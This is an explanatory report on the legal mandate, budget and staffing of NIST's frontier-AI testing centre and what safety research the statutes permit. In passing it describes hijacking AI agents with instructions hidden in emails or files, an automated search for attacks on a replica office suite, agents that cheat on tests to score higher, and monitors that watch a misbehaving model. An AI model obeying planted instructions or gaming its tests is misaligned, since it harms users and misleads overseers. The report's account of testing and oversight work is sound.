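# NIST's non-regulatory measurement mandate and frontier AI safety research

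## NIST, its AI centre and the agencies around it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement laboratory of the United States government. It is a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce, so it cannot make binding rules for companies, license their products or fine them. Since 2023 it has also housed a small centre that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The centre has had three names and is now called CAISSI. Its staff examine these models for capabilities that might endanger national security, write guidance on how to test them, and deal with the companies that build them.

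### What a measurement laboratory does

Most of NIST's work has nothing to do with AI. The institute calibrates other people's instruments, distributes the official time, keeps a public database of software flaws and sells reference materials, one of which is a jar of peanut butter. Buyers pay for the certificate, which lists how much of various fats, vitamins and minerals NIST's chemists found in the batch, with a margin of uncertainty for each figure. A food company's laboratory can test the same peanut butter on its own instruments. If its figure for vitamin E is a tenth too high, its figures for other peanut butters are probably too high as well, and the staff can look for the cause. Two laboratories that have checked themselves against the jar can also compare their results with each other. Policing food labels is the job of a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, and NIST has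 no part in it.

In measurement science, or metrology, researchers check whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, whether someone else would get the same result, and how far off it might be.

With software, the reference object is usually a set of data. In July 2026 NIST presented the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that supplies exclusive data for grading AI models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. In a test of this kind, the laboratory keeps both the questions and the right answers hidden from developers. A model may have taken in a published test during its training, and a high score is then weak evidence of how it will do on fresh questions. Withheld data serve much the same purpose as the peanut butter, because everyone faces the same object and somebody has settled the right answers beforehand. However, a test set loses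 most of its value once it leaks.

### What it would mean to measure a model's safety

AI safety has no unit of measurement or reference standard, so researchers measure narrower quantities that each relate to one danger. For chemical and biological weapons, a common choice is uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it.

Scale AI worked with the centre on DualChem, a test it published in October 2026. It consists of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, chosen by experts and withheld from developers. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the test. They were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale's researchers found that models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk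 and little benefit. Even models that flagged a question as potentially dangerous went on to answer it in most cases.

Of the three questions of metrology, validity is the hardest to answer for that 67%. DualChem scores a model's answers, whereas uplift concerns people's performance. Measuring uplift directly would require two groups of people to attempt the same task, one with the model and one without. DualChem measures something that uplift depends on, which is useful but indirect, because a model can give correct answers that a novice has no idea how to use. NIST's staff are still working out how to measure uplift directly, and in November 2026 they asked for public comment on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

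Methods for making tests repeatable are no better developed. When the centre published draft guidance on automated tests of language models, with comments due by March 2026, its staff wrote in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for making such tests valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge".

The uncertainty in the 67% score depends on what the score is meant to describe. A NIST publication on the statistics of model testing distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, Executive Gov reported. If the 600 questions were a random draw from all such questions, the standard error of a score p would be the square root of p(1 − p)/600. For p = 0.67 that is about 1.9 percentage points, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to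 71% for the model's accuracy on dual-use chemistry in general. But experts picked the questions rather than drawing them at random, so the true uncertainty could well be larger, and the formula cannot be used to estimate by how much.

Some dangers are easier to measure, including the hijacking of AI agents, which are models that act on a computer for a user. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or file that it will read. The centre's staff built a replica of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They also built a system that searches for effective attacks by trial, selection and variation, and they record how much searching it takes to break each model. NIST (2026) described this work in slides for its outside advisers and explained that staff test this way because fixed sets of attacks often make models look more robust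 than they are against an attacker who adapts.

Much AI safety research is not measurement, such as finding a way to train a model so that its refusals track the danger of the question, or designing software that limits what a hijacked agent can reach. The two kinds of work need each other, since nobody can tell whether a new training method works without measuring what it is meant to improve. But they require different staff, equipment and access. A laboratory can run a good test on a model with only permission to query it, while changing how a company trains its models requires the company's cooperation or a comparable model of one's own.

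### Three names for one centre

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, the United States and Britain each created such an institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The US institute described its purpose as advancing the science of AI safety. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, and it tested a model jointly with its British counterpart before the model's release.

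On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The centre stayed within NIST and became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, as MacKenzie noted in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Lutnick's department also gave it a new list of tasks. In its present form, on the centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the list has six items:

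- develop guidelines, with other parts of NIST, for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
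- look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later;
- work on test methods and tests with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and help to secure US dominance of international standards.

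The list of tasks does not include the word "safety" or the possibility that a model might deceive its operators or work around their controls, which is a large part of what researchers in the field worry about. The staff have still worked on related subjects, and the terms "security" and "such as" in the list are broad enough to cover a good deal. They have published research on agents that cheat on tests to score higher, and NIST's list of the centre's news includes practices, issued in autumn 2026, for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models. The last task is not measurement, and it fits poorly with the others because a measurement laboratory needs people in other countries to trust its numbers.

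In July 2025 the White House gave NIST more work in America's AI Action Plan, which has more than 90 recommendations, over 25 of which name NIST. The recommendations include support for the science of evaluating AI models, up-to-date tests of national security risks, and studies of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. In April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

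The third name came from a government-wide change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that makes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" the official term for AI. Compton (2026) reported it the same day in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order defines SI by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The official term therefore includes even a simple sales forecasting program, whereas in the technology industry superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The order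 doesn't change statutes, so federal law still uses "artificial intelligence", while agencies' reports use "SI", somewhat unevenly.

By 30 September, NIST had retitled its general topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence* (2017). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), most likely between 29 September, when Trump signed the order, and 12 October, when the new name appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its tasks hardly changed, though the current list uses "SI systems" where the 2025 list, as reproduced by SSTI (a nonprofit that follows science policy), used "AI systems".

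On paper, the centre is a unit of NIST, which hosts its page and signs its publications "NIST CAISSI". FedScoop also placed it at NIST, but an Associated Press story of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The two descriptions are mostly compatible because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, but "independent" fits poorly with the same story's report that the head of the centre's "parent institute" is also the centre's acting director. The AP also reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which bears on its independence more than on its formal place.

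### The centre and the Information Technology Laboratory

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), one of its five main laboratories, is older than the centre and works on both AI and cybersecurity. In the March 2026 slides, NIST gave the two units separate aims. The centre was to support the spread and secure deployment of American AI, follow the competition with China, and protect American AI from adversaries. ITL was to change how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems, help organisations decide how to use them, and work on technical standards. ITL's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme gives organisations the means to evaluate their own systems.

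Roughly, the centre deals with frontier models, the companies that make them and national security, while ITL deals with AI in general and everybody who uses it, but their work overlaps. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) was a joint talk, given in May 2026 by one staff member from each unit, on how the government should respond when AI systems fail. The 2025 task list named ITL as a unit the centre would work with on voluntary standards, but the current list mentions only "NIST staff". NIST also runs Centers for AI in Manufacturing and Critical Infrastructure, which are separate from the centre that tests frontier models. It brought them into the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI (NIST, 2026).

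### The agencies around it

Several larger bodies also fund or carry out research that bears on AI safety. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities to attempt risky technical projects that might give the military an advantage. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies. The Department of Energy runs national laboratories that have some of the world's largest supercomputers and the country's expertise in nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives grants for basic research, mostly to universities. All except the NSF are mission agencies, which pursue research to support an operational task of their own.

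The centre already works with some of these agencies through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce it set up and chairs. In March 2026 the other members were the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, but not IARPA or the NSF. The taskforce lets a small unit draw on experts in pathogens or weapons, and the member agencies get the findings for their own use.

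Coordinating other agencies does not amount to governing an industry, however. The AP story compared AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and then sets standards that manufacturers must meet. NIST can test AI models if the companies give it access, and can publish the results if its superiors allow it. It has no power to set binding standards, which leaves the question of what it can contribute to the safety of frontier AI.

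## What the law lets NIST do, and the powers it lacks

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Most of NIST's come from the NIST Act, which Congress passed in 1901 and has amended many times. The Act is a chapter of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the collection of federal statutes. Section 272 (cited as 15 U.S.C. 272) lists NIST's general functions, section 278h-1 covers AI, and section 278g-3 covers the security of the government's own computers.

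In these sections, "shall" imposes a duty on an agency and "may" gives it permission. An agency that Congress asks to "support" a standard has a smaller role than one that can "prescribe" it, because companies are free to ignore a standard that nobody has prescribed.

### The general functions

*Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), section 272 in the U.S. Code, establishes NIST as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" and gives it 13 functions. Among other things, NIST is to keep the national standards of measurement, help industry develop measurement methods, work out methods for testing equipment and systems, and advise government and industry on technical problems. American companies are the main beneficiaries. Congress mostly described the functions with the verbs "assist", "facilitate", "cooperate", "coordinate" and "advise". Where it used "develop",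 NIST is to develop things for others to use, such as test methods.

Congress then listed 32 activities that NIST may undertake to perform these functions. Many concern older technologies, such as ionising radiation and fire-resistant building materials. Neither list mentions artificial intelligence, but a few of the activities easily cover it. NIST may research standards and test methods for computers, and may do whatever research in mathematics, statistics and computer science it needs to support its functions. The final item covers any similar activity that the Director finds appropriate. NIST cites both lists as its programme authorities.

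The law lets NIST do more than measurement. One of its functions is to help industry develop technology that makes products more reliable, and it may also join companies in research on "new basic and generic technologies". These provisions could authorize a joint project with an AI company on a training method that makes models more reliable, even though that work would not be measurement. NIST would have a harder time defending the same project if no company wanted it, since the function is to assist industry.

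Congress gave all these functions to the Commerce Secretary, "acting through" the Director of NIST. The Director therefore answers to the Secretary on how NIST uses its powers, including which permitted activities it takes up.

### The AI provision

Section 278h-1 of the U.S. Code, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence act, gives NIST four duties. The institute must advance "collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines" and related methods for AI. It must also support a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems, technical standards that promote trustworthy AI, and standards for testing training data and applications for bias.

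Safety comes up mainly in a separate list of things the Director may do. These include supporting measurement research, best practices and voluntary standards on "safety and robustness", which Congress said includes assurance, verification, security, control and resistance to attack. The list also covers auditing mechanisms and benchmarks for safety, documentation of models, and any other area the Director considers critical to trustworthy AI. So NIST has a duty to work on tests for bias but mostly just permission to work on safety, and a Director who dropped most of the safety research would probably break no law. NIST would still have a small duty to define safety, among other aspects of trustworthiness, in its risk framework.

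The word "control" happens to help the centre, because AI safety researchers use it for methods that stop a model from doing harm even if the model is trying to, such as having a second model watch its actions. In 2020 legislators probably had something more ordinary in mind, but the word does cover this research. The Director's authority, though, is to support "measurement research". A study of how often a monitor catches a misbehaving model fits that phrase well. NIST would have to justify inventing a better monitor, which fits less well, under the general functions or as a step towards a test.

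Congress described the risk framework in more detail than anything else in the section. It gave NIST two years to work with other bodies on a voluntary framework with methods for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It also barred NIST from using the framework to require any particular product or service. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and companies can ignore it without hearing from NIST.

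In 2022 Congress gave NIST the power to set up testbeds, including virtual ones, for examining the conditions that lead AI systems to fail or let attackers in. The replica office suite in which the centre's staff try to hijack AI agents closely fits this description. The Director may also produce secure, curated data sets, which could include test questions that developers never see, and may pay outside researchers through contracts and grants. Congress also told the Director that year, in the U.S. Code section *Artificial intelligence*, to continue supporting the development of AI. The funding ceilings in section 278h-1 stop at fiscal year 2025, but the powers have no end date.

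The centre's draft guide on uplift is an example of what the section permits. NIST published it as draft Special Publication 2400-801 and is taking comments until 22 February. When it is final, companies will be free to measure uplift in another way or not measure it.

### Security standards for the government's own computers

Congress used firmer language in section 278g-3 of the U.S. Code, *Computer standards program*, which says NIST "shall" develop standards and guidelines, including minimum requirements, for the information systems that federal agencies use or that contractors run for them. NIST must also study security weaknesses, help agencies deal with incidents, and evaluate commercially available information technology that agencies might adopt for security. In 2022 Congress added performance standards for high-risk biometric systems, such as facial recognition, to NIST's duties.

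An AI model used inside a federal department is part of an information system, so NIST can write security standards that cover it. NIST's duty to evaluate commercial technology may give some of the centre's tests a stronger legal basis than the AI provision does. If agencies are considering using a commercial AI agent to handle sensitive files, NIST seems close to obliged to test how easily an attacker can hijack it, at least where the agent has a security role.

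The section covers only information security, which federal law defines as protection against unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. That definition covers an AI agent that leaks files, but not a chatbot that gives a member of the public accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. The section also excludes national security systems, such as those used for classified or intelligence work. NIST and the NSA agree on guidelines for identifying these systems, but other parts of the government set the standards for them.

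### How a NIST document becomes binding

NIST's standards for federal computers can become compulsory, though NIST does not make them so. The procedure for a Federal Information Processing Standard, or FIPS, combines section 278g-3 with a provision in title 40 of the U.S. Code:

1. NIST drafts the standard. It must consult other agencies, among them the departments of Defense and Energy and the NSA, and let the public comment.
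2. NIST sends the draft to the Commerce Secretary, with a recommendation on how far to make it binding.
3. The Secretary decides within six months, under the President's direction and in coordination with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. Minimum requirements for information security must become "compulsory and binding". For other standards the Secretary has a choice.
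4. The President can reject or change the standard, but can't delegate that decision and has to give public notice of it.

Agencies must then comply, and an agency's head may set stricter rules for the agency's own systems. Before 2002 the Secretary could grant an agency a written waiver from a standard, for instance if compliance would harm its work, but the current statute has no such provision.

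FIPS 199, which dates from 2004, requires federal agencies to rate their systems as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a breach could do. FIPS 200, from 2006, requires them to protect each system with suitable measures from Special Publication 800-53, a NIST catalogue of security controls. The catalogue is only a guideline, so a private hospital may choose whether to use it, but federal agencies must use it because FIPS 200 is binding and refers to it.

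The security standards for federal information systems also cover systems that a contractor operates on an agency's behalf. An AI company running a model for a federal department would therefore have to meet them for that system, but not for its public chatbot.

Anyone with authority of their own can do something similar. A state legislature could require AI developers to follow NIST's guide on uplift, and a buyer could write the guide into a contract. The obligation would come from the legislature or the buyer, and NIST's part is to make the guide good enough to adopt. Its staff should therefore write requirements specific enough to check. An inspector can check whether a company ran a trial with a control group of a certain size, but not, in any useful sense, whether it "considered" the risk of uplift. Until somebody works out how to run such a trial properly, a legislature that wants to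 limit uplift has little to refer to.

### The centre's place in law

None of these sections names the centre, which did not exist until 2023. Congress last amended the *National Institute of Standards and Technology Act* in December 2022, according to the government's compilation. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, described the centre's responsibilities as "not currently codified". The centre's page cites no statute. On another page, NIST says that Secretary Lutnick designated the centre as industry's contact point and that the centre received seventeen tasks under the AI Action Plan.

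The centre's legal basis is therefore the Secretary's control of the department and NIST's existing functions, and it has no powers that NIST lacks. Congress can set aside money for it in an annual spending act, but funding alone does not make it permanent or give it authority over companies. The Secretary can rename it and rewrite its tasks in a single announcement, as Lutnick did in June 2025, and could presumably close it. If it closed, NIST would still have its duties under the AI provision, so another part of the institute would have to continue work on standards for trustworthy AI.

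Every task on the centre's list must also fall under one of NIST's functions. Testing models and writing guidelines clearly do. Assessing the state of international competition can be treated as technical advice to the government. Guarding American companies against foreign regulation is less like laboratory work, and its best legal basis is probably the Secretary's role, in section 272, as the President's adviser on standards policy and competitiveness.

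### What NIST cannot do to an AI company

A company that refuses to show NIST its model breaks no law that NIST administers. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, tests unreleased models because developers agree to it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI has no right to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a company's internal test results, or records of an accident.

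NIST cannot set binding limits. Suppose its staff developed a sound test of how much a model helps people make biological weapons, and recommended that nobody release a model above a certain score. A developer whose model exceeded that score could still release it the same day. It would not need a licence from NIST or have to wait for NIST to finish its own tests, and NIST could not fine it. The White House's AI safety pact of September 2026 did not change this, because it is also voluntary (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

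Section 272 is a weak basis for claiming these powers, although it authorises the Secretary to take "all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter". Those purposes are those of a laboratory that assists and advises, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies operate, forbids an agency to demand reports, carry out inspections or impose penalties without authority in law. When Congress has wanted NIST to have powers of compulsion, it has described them at length, as it did for investigating building collapses.

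When NIST works on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, Congress explicitly bars it from requiring companies to use particular products or to build them in a particular way. Federal, state and local agencies also may not use information that companies give NIST for this work to regulate those companies. This protection makes companies more willing to talk about their weaknesses. The AI provision has no equivalent, so an AI company that shares unflattering test results with the centre must rely on its agreement with the centre, or on general trade secret law, for protection from regulators.

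The Commerce Department is less restricted than NIST. In June 2026 it used export controls, which Congress created under separate laws, to block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested the model days before but had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. The Commerce Secretary, who oversees NIST, can thus use the powers of another part of the department to block access to a model without first asking NIST to measure it.

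### Where NIST can compel people

It would be easy to conclude that a non-regulatory body cannot compel anything, but NIST itself is a counterexample. In October 2002, a year after the collapse of the World Trade Center, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act. It allows the NIST Director to send investigators after a building failure that has killed many people or could have done so. Under the U.S. Code's *Composition of Teams* and the sections that follow it, a team includes at least one NIST employee as well as outside experts, and has considerable powers:

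- its members may enter the site once they have shown credentials and written notice;
- they may inspect design, construction and maintenance records, test parts of the building and take them away;
- the Director may hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over evidence, anywhere in the country;
- if somebody disobeys a subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

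A team's investigation has priority over those of most other federal agencies and, since 2022, over civil lawsuits. The exceptions are investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board and cases in which the Attorney General suspects a crime. Investigators must avoid disrupting the owner's services unnecessarily, preserve evidence as far as they can and brief the public regularly. After the team reports, most of the records it collected become available to anyone who asks. The programme is still active, and NIST (2026) scheduled a meeting of its advisory committee for 23 and 24 September.

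These powers cover only fact-finding. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction* (2015), the Act cannot be read to let NIST require building standards, codes or practices. Under the U.S. Code's *National Institute of Standards and Technology actions* (2022), after a team reports, NIST must carry out the research the team recommends, or enable or encourage others to do it. It must also "promote" and "encourage" the adoption of the team's recommendations.

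Suppose a team finds that a tower fell because the joints between its floors and columns gave way at a certain temperature. That finding is a measurement. If the team advises builders to use joints that survive higher temperatures, that is a recommendation. A city that refuses to permit a new tower without such joints is regulating. If the owner of the fallen tower hides the drawings from the team, he can end up in contempt of court. The owner of an identical tower can ignore the team's advice until the city changes its code. The federal government could not simply order the change nationwide under existing law, because its jurisdiction is mostly limited to federal and military buildings and a few national rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations*.

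Subpoenas and building codes both carry the force of law. A subpoena lets investigators compel particular people to reveal what they know about a past event, while a regulator sets rules for what a whole industry may do in the future and must decide how much safety is worth how much money. Engineers can determine why a joint failed, but they have no special authority on how to weigh safety against cost, which is a good reason not to give that decision to a laboratory.

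Congress could therefore give NIST power to investigate AI accidents without turning it into a regulator, and a draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) includes an optional study of what further authority the centre should have. But building safety teams go in after a failure, so a copy of the Act for AI would help investigators find out why an agent had damaged a hospital's records, but would not give them access to a model before release. The owner of a collapsed building also has little further business with NIST, whereas the centre needs AI companies to keep handing over their models, and they might share less with a body that could later put their engineers under oath. After a serious accident, however, a company facing lawsuits would have strong reason to stop cooperating voluntarily, just when investigators most needed its records.

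### Which safety research the statutes cover

In most of the clear cases in the table below, NIST measures something or writes down how to measure it. Most of the arguable cases are projects that NIST could justify as a step towards a test or as help for industry, but that would be harder to defend for their own sake. These classifications are interpretations of the legal text, and government lawyers might well place some activities differently.

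| Activity | Status | Basis in the statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing benchmarks and guides for testing dangerous capabilities | Clearly authorised | Measurement research, benchmarks and best practices in the AI provision |
| Running trials that compare people with and without a model | Clearly authorised | Measurement research on safety in the AI provision |
| Building simulated environments in which to attack AI agents | Clearly authorised | Testbeds, which Congress added to the AI provision in 2022 |
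| Measuring how well monitoring and containment restrain a model | Clearly authorised | "Control" is among the safety topics in the AI provision |
| Drafting security standards for AI systems in civilian agencies | Clearly authorised, and partly a duty | The computer security provision; the Commerce Secretary makes the standards binding |
| Paying universities to study how to measure safety | Clearly authorised | Contracts and grants in the AI provision and the general functions |
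| Developing new ways to interpret a model's internal workings | Arguable | NIST must define interpretability; new techniques need a link to testing or to industry's needs |
| Inventing training methods that make models safer | Arguable | Help for industry with product reliability, and joint research with companies |
| Training a large model of its own | Arguable | Defensible as an object to test methods on, but not as a product |
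| Testing foreign models for political slant | Arguable | Possibly part of the duty on standards for detecting bias |
| Investigating an AI accident with the company's consent | Arguable | Technical advice to industry; the computer security provision covers agencies' own incidents |
| Investigating an AI accident with subpoenas | Outside the statute | The power exists only for building failures |
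| Setting security standards for military and intelligence AI systems | Outside the statute | Congress excluded national security systems |
| Requiring a company to hand over a model for testing | Outside the statute | No section provides for it |
| Licensing models, delaying their release or fining developers | Outside the statute | No section provides for it |

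## Money, staff and grants

Congress funds NIST one year at a time. For fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, it allowed the centre up to $10 million. Much of the research that the statutes clearly permit is expensive. For example, a trial that compares people with and without a model needs participants, supervisors and perhaps a working laboratory. The budget therefore largely determines how much of the permitted research gets done, and how much of it the centre can pay outsiders to do.

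### The centre's share of NIST's budget

President Trump signed the 2026 spending act that covers NIST on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it funds, according to the fedbudgetguy newsletter's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The act's explanatory statement sets the sum for the centre. Agencies normally follow such statements because the same congressional committees decide their next budget. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quoted the instructions: "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the centre. The statement therefore sets a minimum for AI as a whole but only a maximum for the centre, so NIST could spend $6 million on the centre without defying Congress.

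NIST's AI programme received $56 million in 2026 and has 93 positions, which cover all of NIST's AI work, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The centre's $10 million is less than a fifth of the programme's money and about 0.5 per cent of NIST's total of $1.85 billion. In the same year, Congress put $663 million of NIST's budget into earmarks, projects that members of Congress pick themselves.

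For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $73 million for AI, with the whole increase going to the centre. NIST put the centre's existing base at $11 million and the increase at about $16 million, for a total of about $27 million. In June 2026, however, *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), showed the centre growing from $11 million to $28 million.

The difference probably comes from an inflation adjustment. NIST added $0.947 million to the AI programme's $56 million to cover rising costs, making its 2027 base $56.947 million. A budget of $73 million is an increase of $16.05 million from that base, or $17 million from the original $56 million. Gates and Szakal used the $17 million figure. If the centre's base of $11 million is Congress's $10 million plus the same adjustment, rounded, then they counted the adjustment twice and the right total is $27 million. The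 arithmetic fits, though NIST may have had some other reason.

In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only about $38 million of it. The programme had 81 positions but the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. The federal hiring freeze that Trump ordered in January 2025 probably explains part of the shortfall. For 2026 NIST planned to commit $70 million, including about $14 million left over from earlier years. The case for giving the centre a bigger appropriation depends partly on whether it could hire fast enough to use the money.

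### The 2027 budget so far

Congress has not yet passed a budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The House and Senate have each drafted one, and both would give NIST considerably more than the White House requested.

| Budget, in millions of dollars | NIST's laboratory programmes, without earmarks | All of NIST, without earmarks | All of NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | 857.2 | 1,157.0 | 1,157.0 |
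| 2026, enacted | 843.9 | 1,183.9 | 1,847.1 |
| 2027, White House request | 729.2 | 854.0 | 854.0 |
| 2027, House bill | 725.4 | 1,025.2 | 1,299.8 |

The figures come from Gates and Szakal. A House subcommittee passed its bill on 30 April by eight votes to six, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against, as McKenzie (2026) reported for the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The full committee advanced it in May, according to AIP (2026). The extra money in the House bill is mostly for earmarks and for a programme that advises small manufacturers, which the White House wants to end. The laboratories, which fund the AI programme, would get slightly less than the White House requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the cut to the laboratories at $119 million from the 2026 level. So if the centre is to grow under the House bill, some other research will have to shrink.

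The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 12 November, after a delay that McKenzie (2026) called long in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. The bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary lists AI among the fields the money is for but gives no separate sum for the centre, and neither do the totals for the House bill. In 2026 the explanatory statement set the centre's share, and the same may well happen again.

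A stopgap law called a continuing resolution funds the government until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws generally keep agencies at the previous year's funding rate and stop them from starting new programmes. The centre therefore most likely still has about $10 million a year, and it can't safely recruit for posts that have been requested but not funded.

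OpenAI urged policymakers to put more money into the centre, according to ABC News. Some people think the centre's closer ties to the White House could bring more funding, although critics worry about how those ties will affect its findings. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only sets a ceiling on funding. Legislators have proposed authorising $20 million and $100 million, but the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money.

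### What another $16 million would buy

NIST itemised the requested increase, which makes it the best available guide to how the centre would spend money.

| Item | Millions of dollars | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 5.08 | 32% |
| Research and development contracts | 2.96 | 18% |
| Other services bought outside government | 2.13 | 13% |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1.92 | 12% |
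| Equipment | 1.83 | 11% |
| Grants | 0.83 | 5% |
| Everything else, such as supplies and services from other agencies | 1.30 | 8% |
| Total | 16.05 | |

(The shares add up to 99% because of rounding.)

About a third of the requested money would pay for the centre's own staff, and nearly a quarter would go to outside researchers through contracts and grants. With a contract, an agency buys something for its own use, such as a set of test questions or a simulated computer network to attack. A grant pays for research that the recipient designs and mostly controls. A laboratory that has to deliver tests on a schedule will tend to prefer contracts, and NIST asked for more than three times as much for research contracts as for grants.

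If a university project with a postdoctoral researcher, a student and part of a professor's time costs around $300,000 a year, the $0.83 million for grants would support two or three projects. A server with eight of the chips that AI companies use costs something like $300,000 to $400,000, so the $1.83 million for equipment would buy about five. That is enough to run a downloadable model and experiment on it, but far too little to train a frontier model, so researchers at the centre will continue to depend on other people's models whatever Congress decides about the request.

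NIST would spend about $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign systems for their performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That could include testing models for political slant, which would leave less money for testing how well a monitor catches a misbehaving agent. The request sets aside no money for work on controlling AI systems or on deception by them, though staff could fit some of either into the $5 million.

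The White House requested an increase for only one NIST research programme, AI. It proposed to cut biotechnology by 35%, quantum science by 32% and fundamental metrology by about 21%, or $52.9 million. The centre's increase would be less than a third of the metrology cut. The cuts could hurt the centre indirectly, because its staff need chemists and biologists to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, and statisticians to work out how far a score can be trusted. Some of these experts work elsewhere in NIST.

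### How many people, and at what pay

The increase would create 34 positions, which NIST listed as 21 at a salary of $143,913, ten at $169,279 and three support posts at $77,771. The positions include research scientists, evaluation scientists, two senior specialists in cyber offence and two "members of technical staff", a title borrowed from AI companies. NIST assumed that it would lose a quarter of the staff time in the first year while it filled the posts, leaving the equivalent of 25 full-time staff.

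NIST's budgeted salaries are well below those at leading AI developers, which have advertised research posts at base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000, plus shares. The staff listed in NIST's budget submission average about $145,500, so one researcher at $500,000 costs as much in salary as three or four of them. NIST has some room to pay more, since the same submission puts staff of equivalent grades in its manufacturing programme at $187,093 and $197,200. The salaries behind the $145,500 average are presumably starting salaries. But even the manufacturing salaries are less than half of what a good evaluator could earn at a company whose models the centre tests.

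Some people will take the lower salary because they think the work matters or because they want to see unreleased models from several companies, which no single company can offer, but keeping them is difficult. A test of whether an agent can break into a network depends heavily on the skill of the person who sets up the agent, and a weak tester will tend to find that a dangerous model is harmless. When an experienced tester leaves for a company, the centre therefore has fewer staff and its results become less valid.

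Pay is only part of the staffing problem. ABC News reported that the centre's new director lost the job in April 2026, within days of starting, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. Other staff have left too. Anyone choosing between a steady company job and a post at the centre would find these departures hard to overlook.

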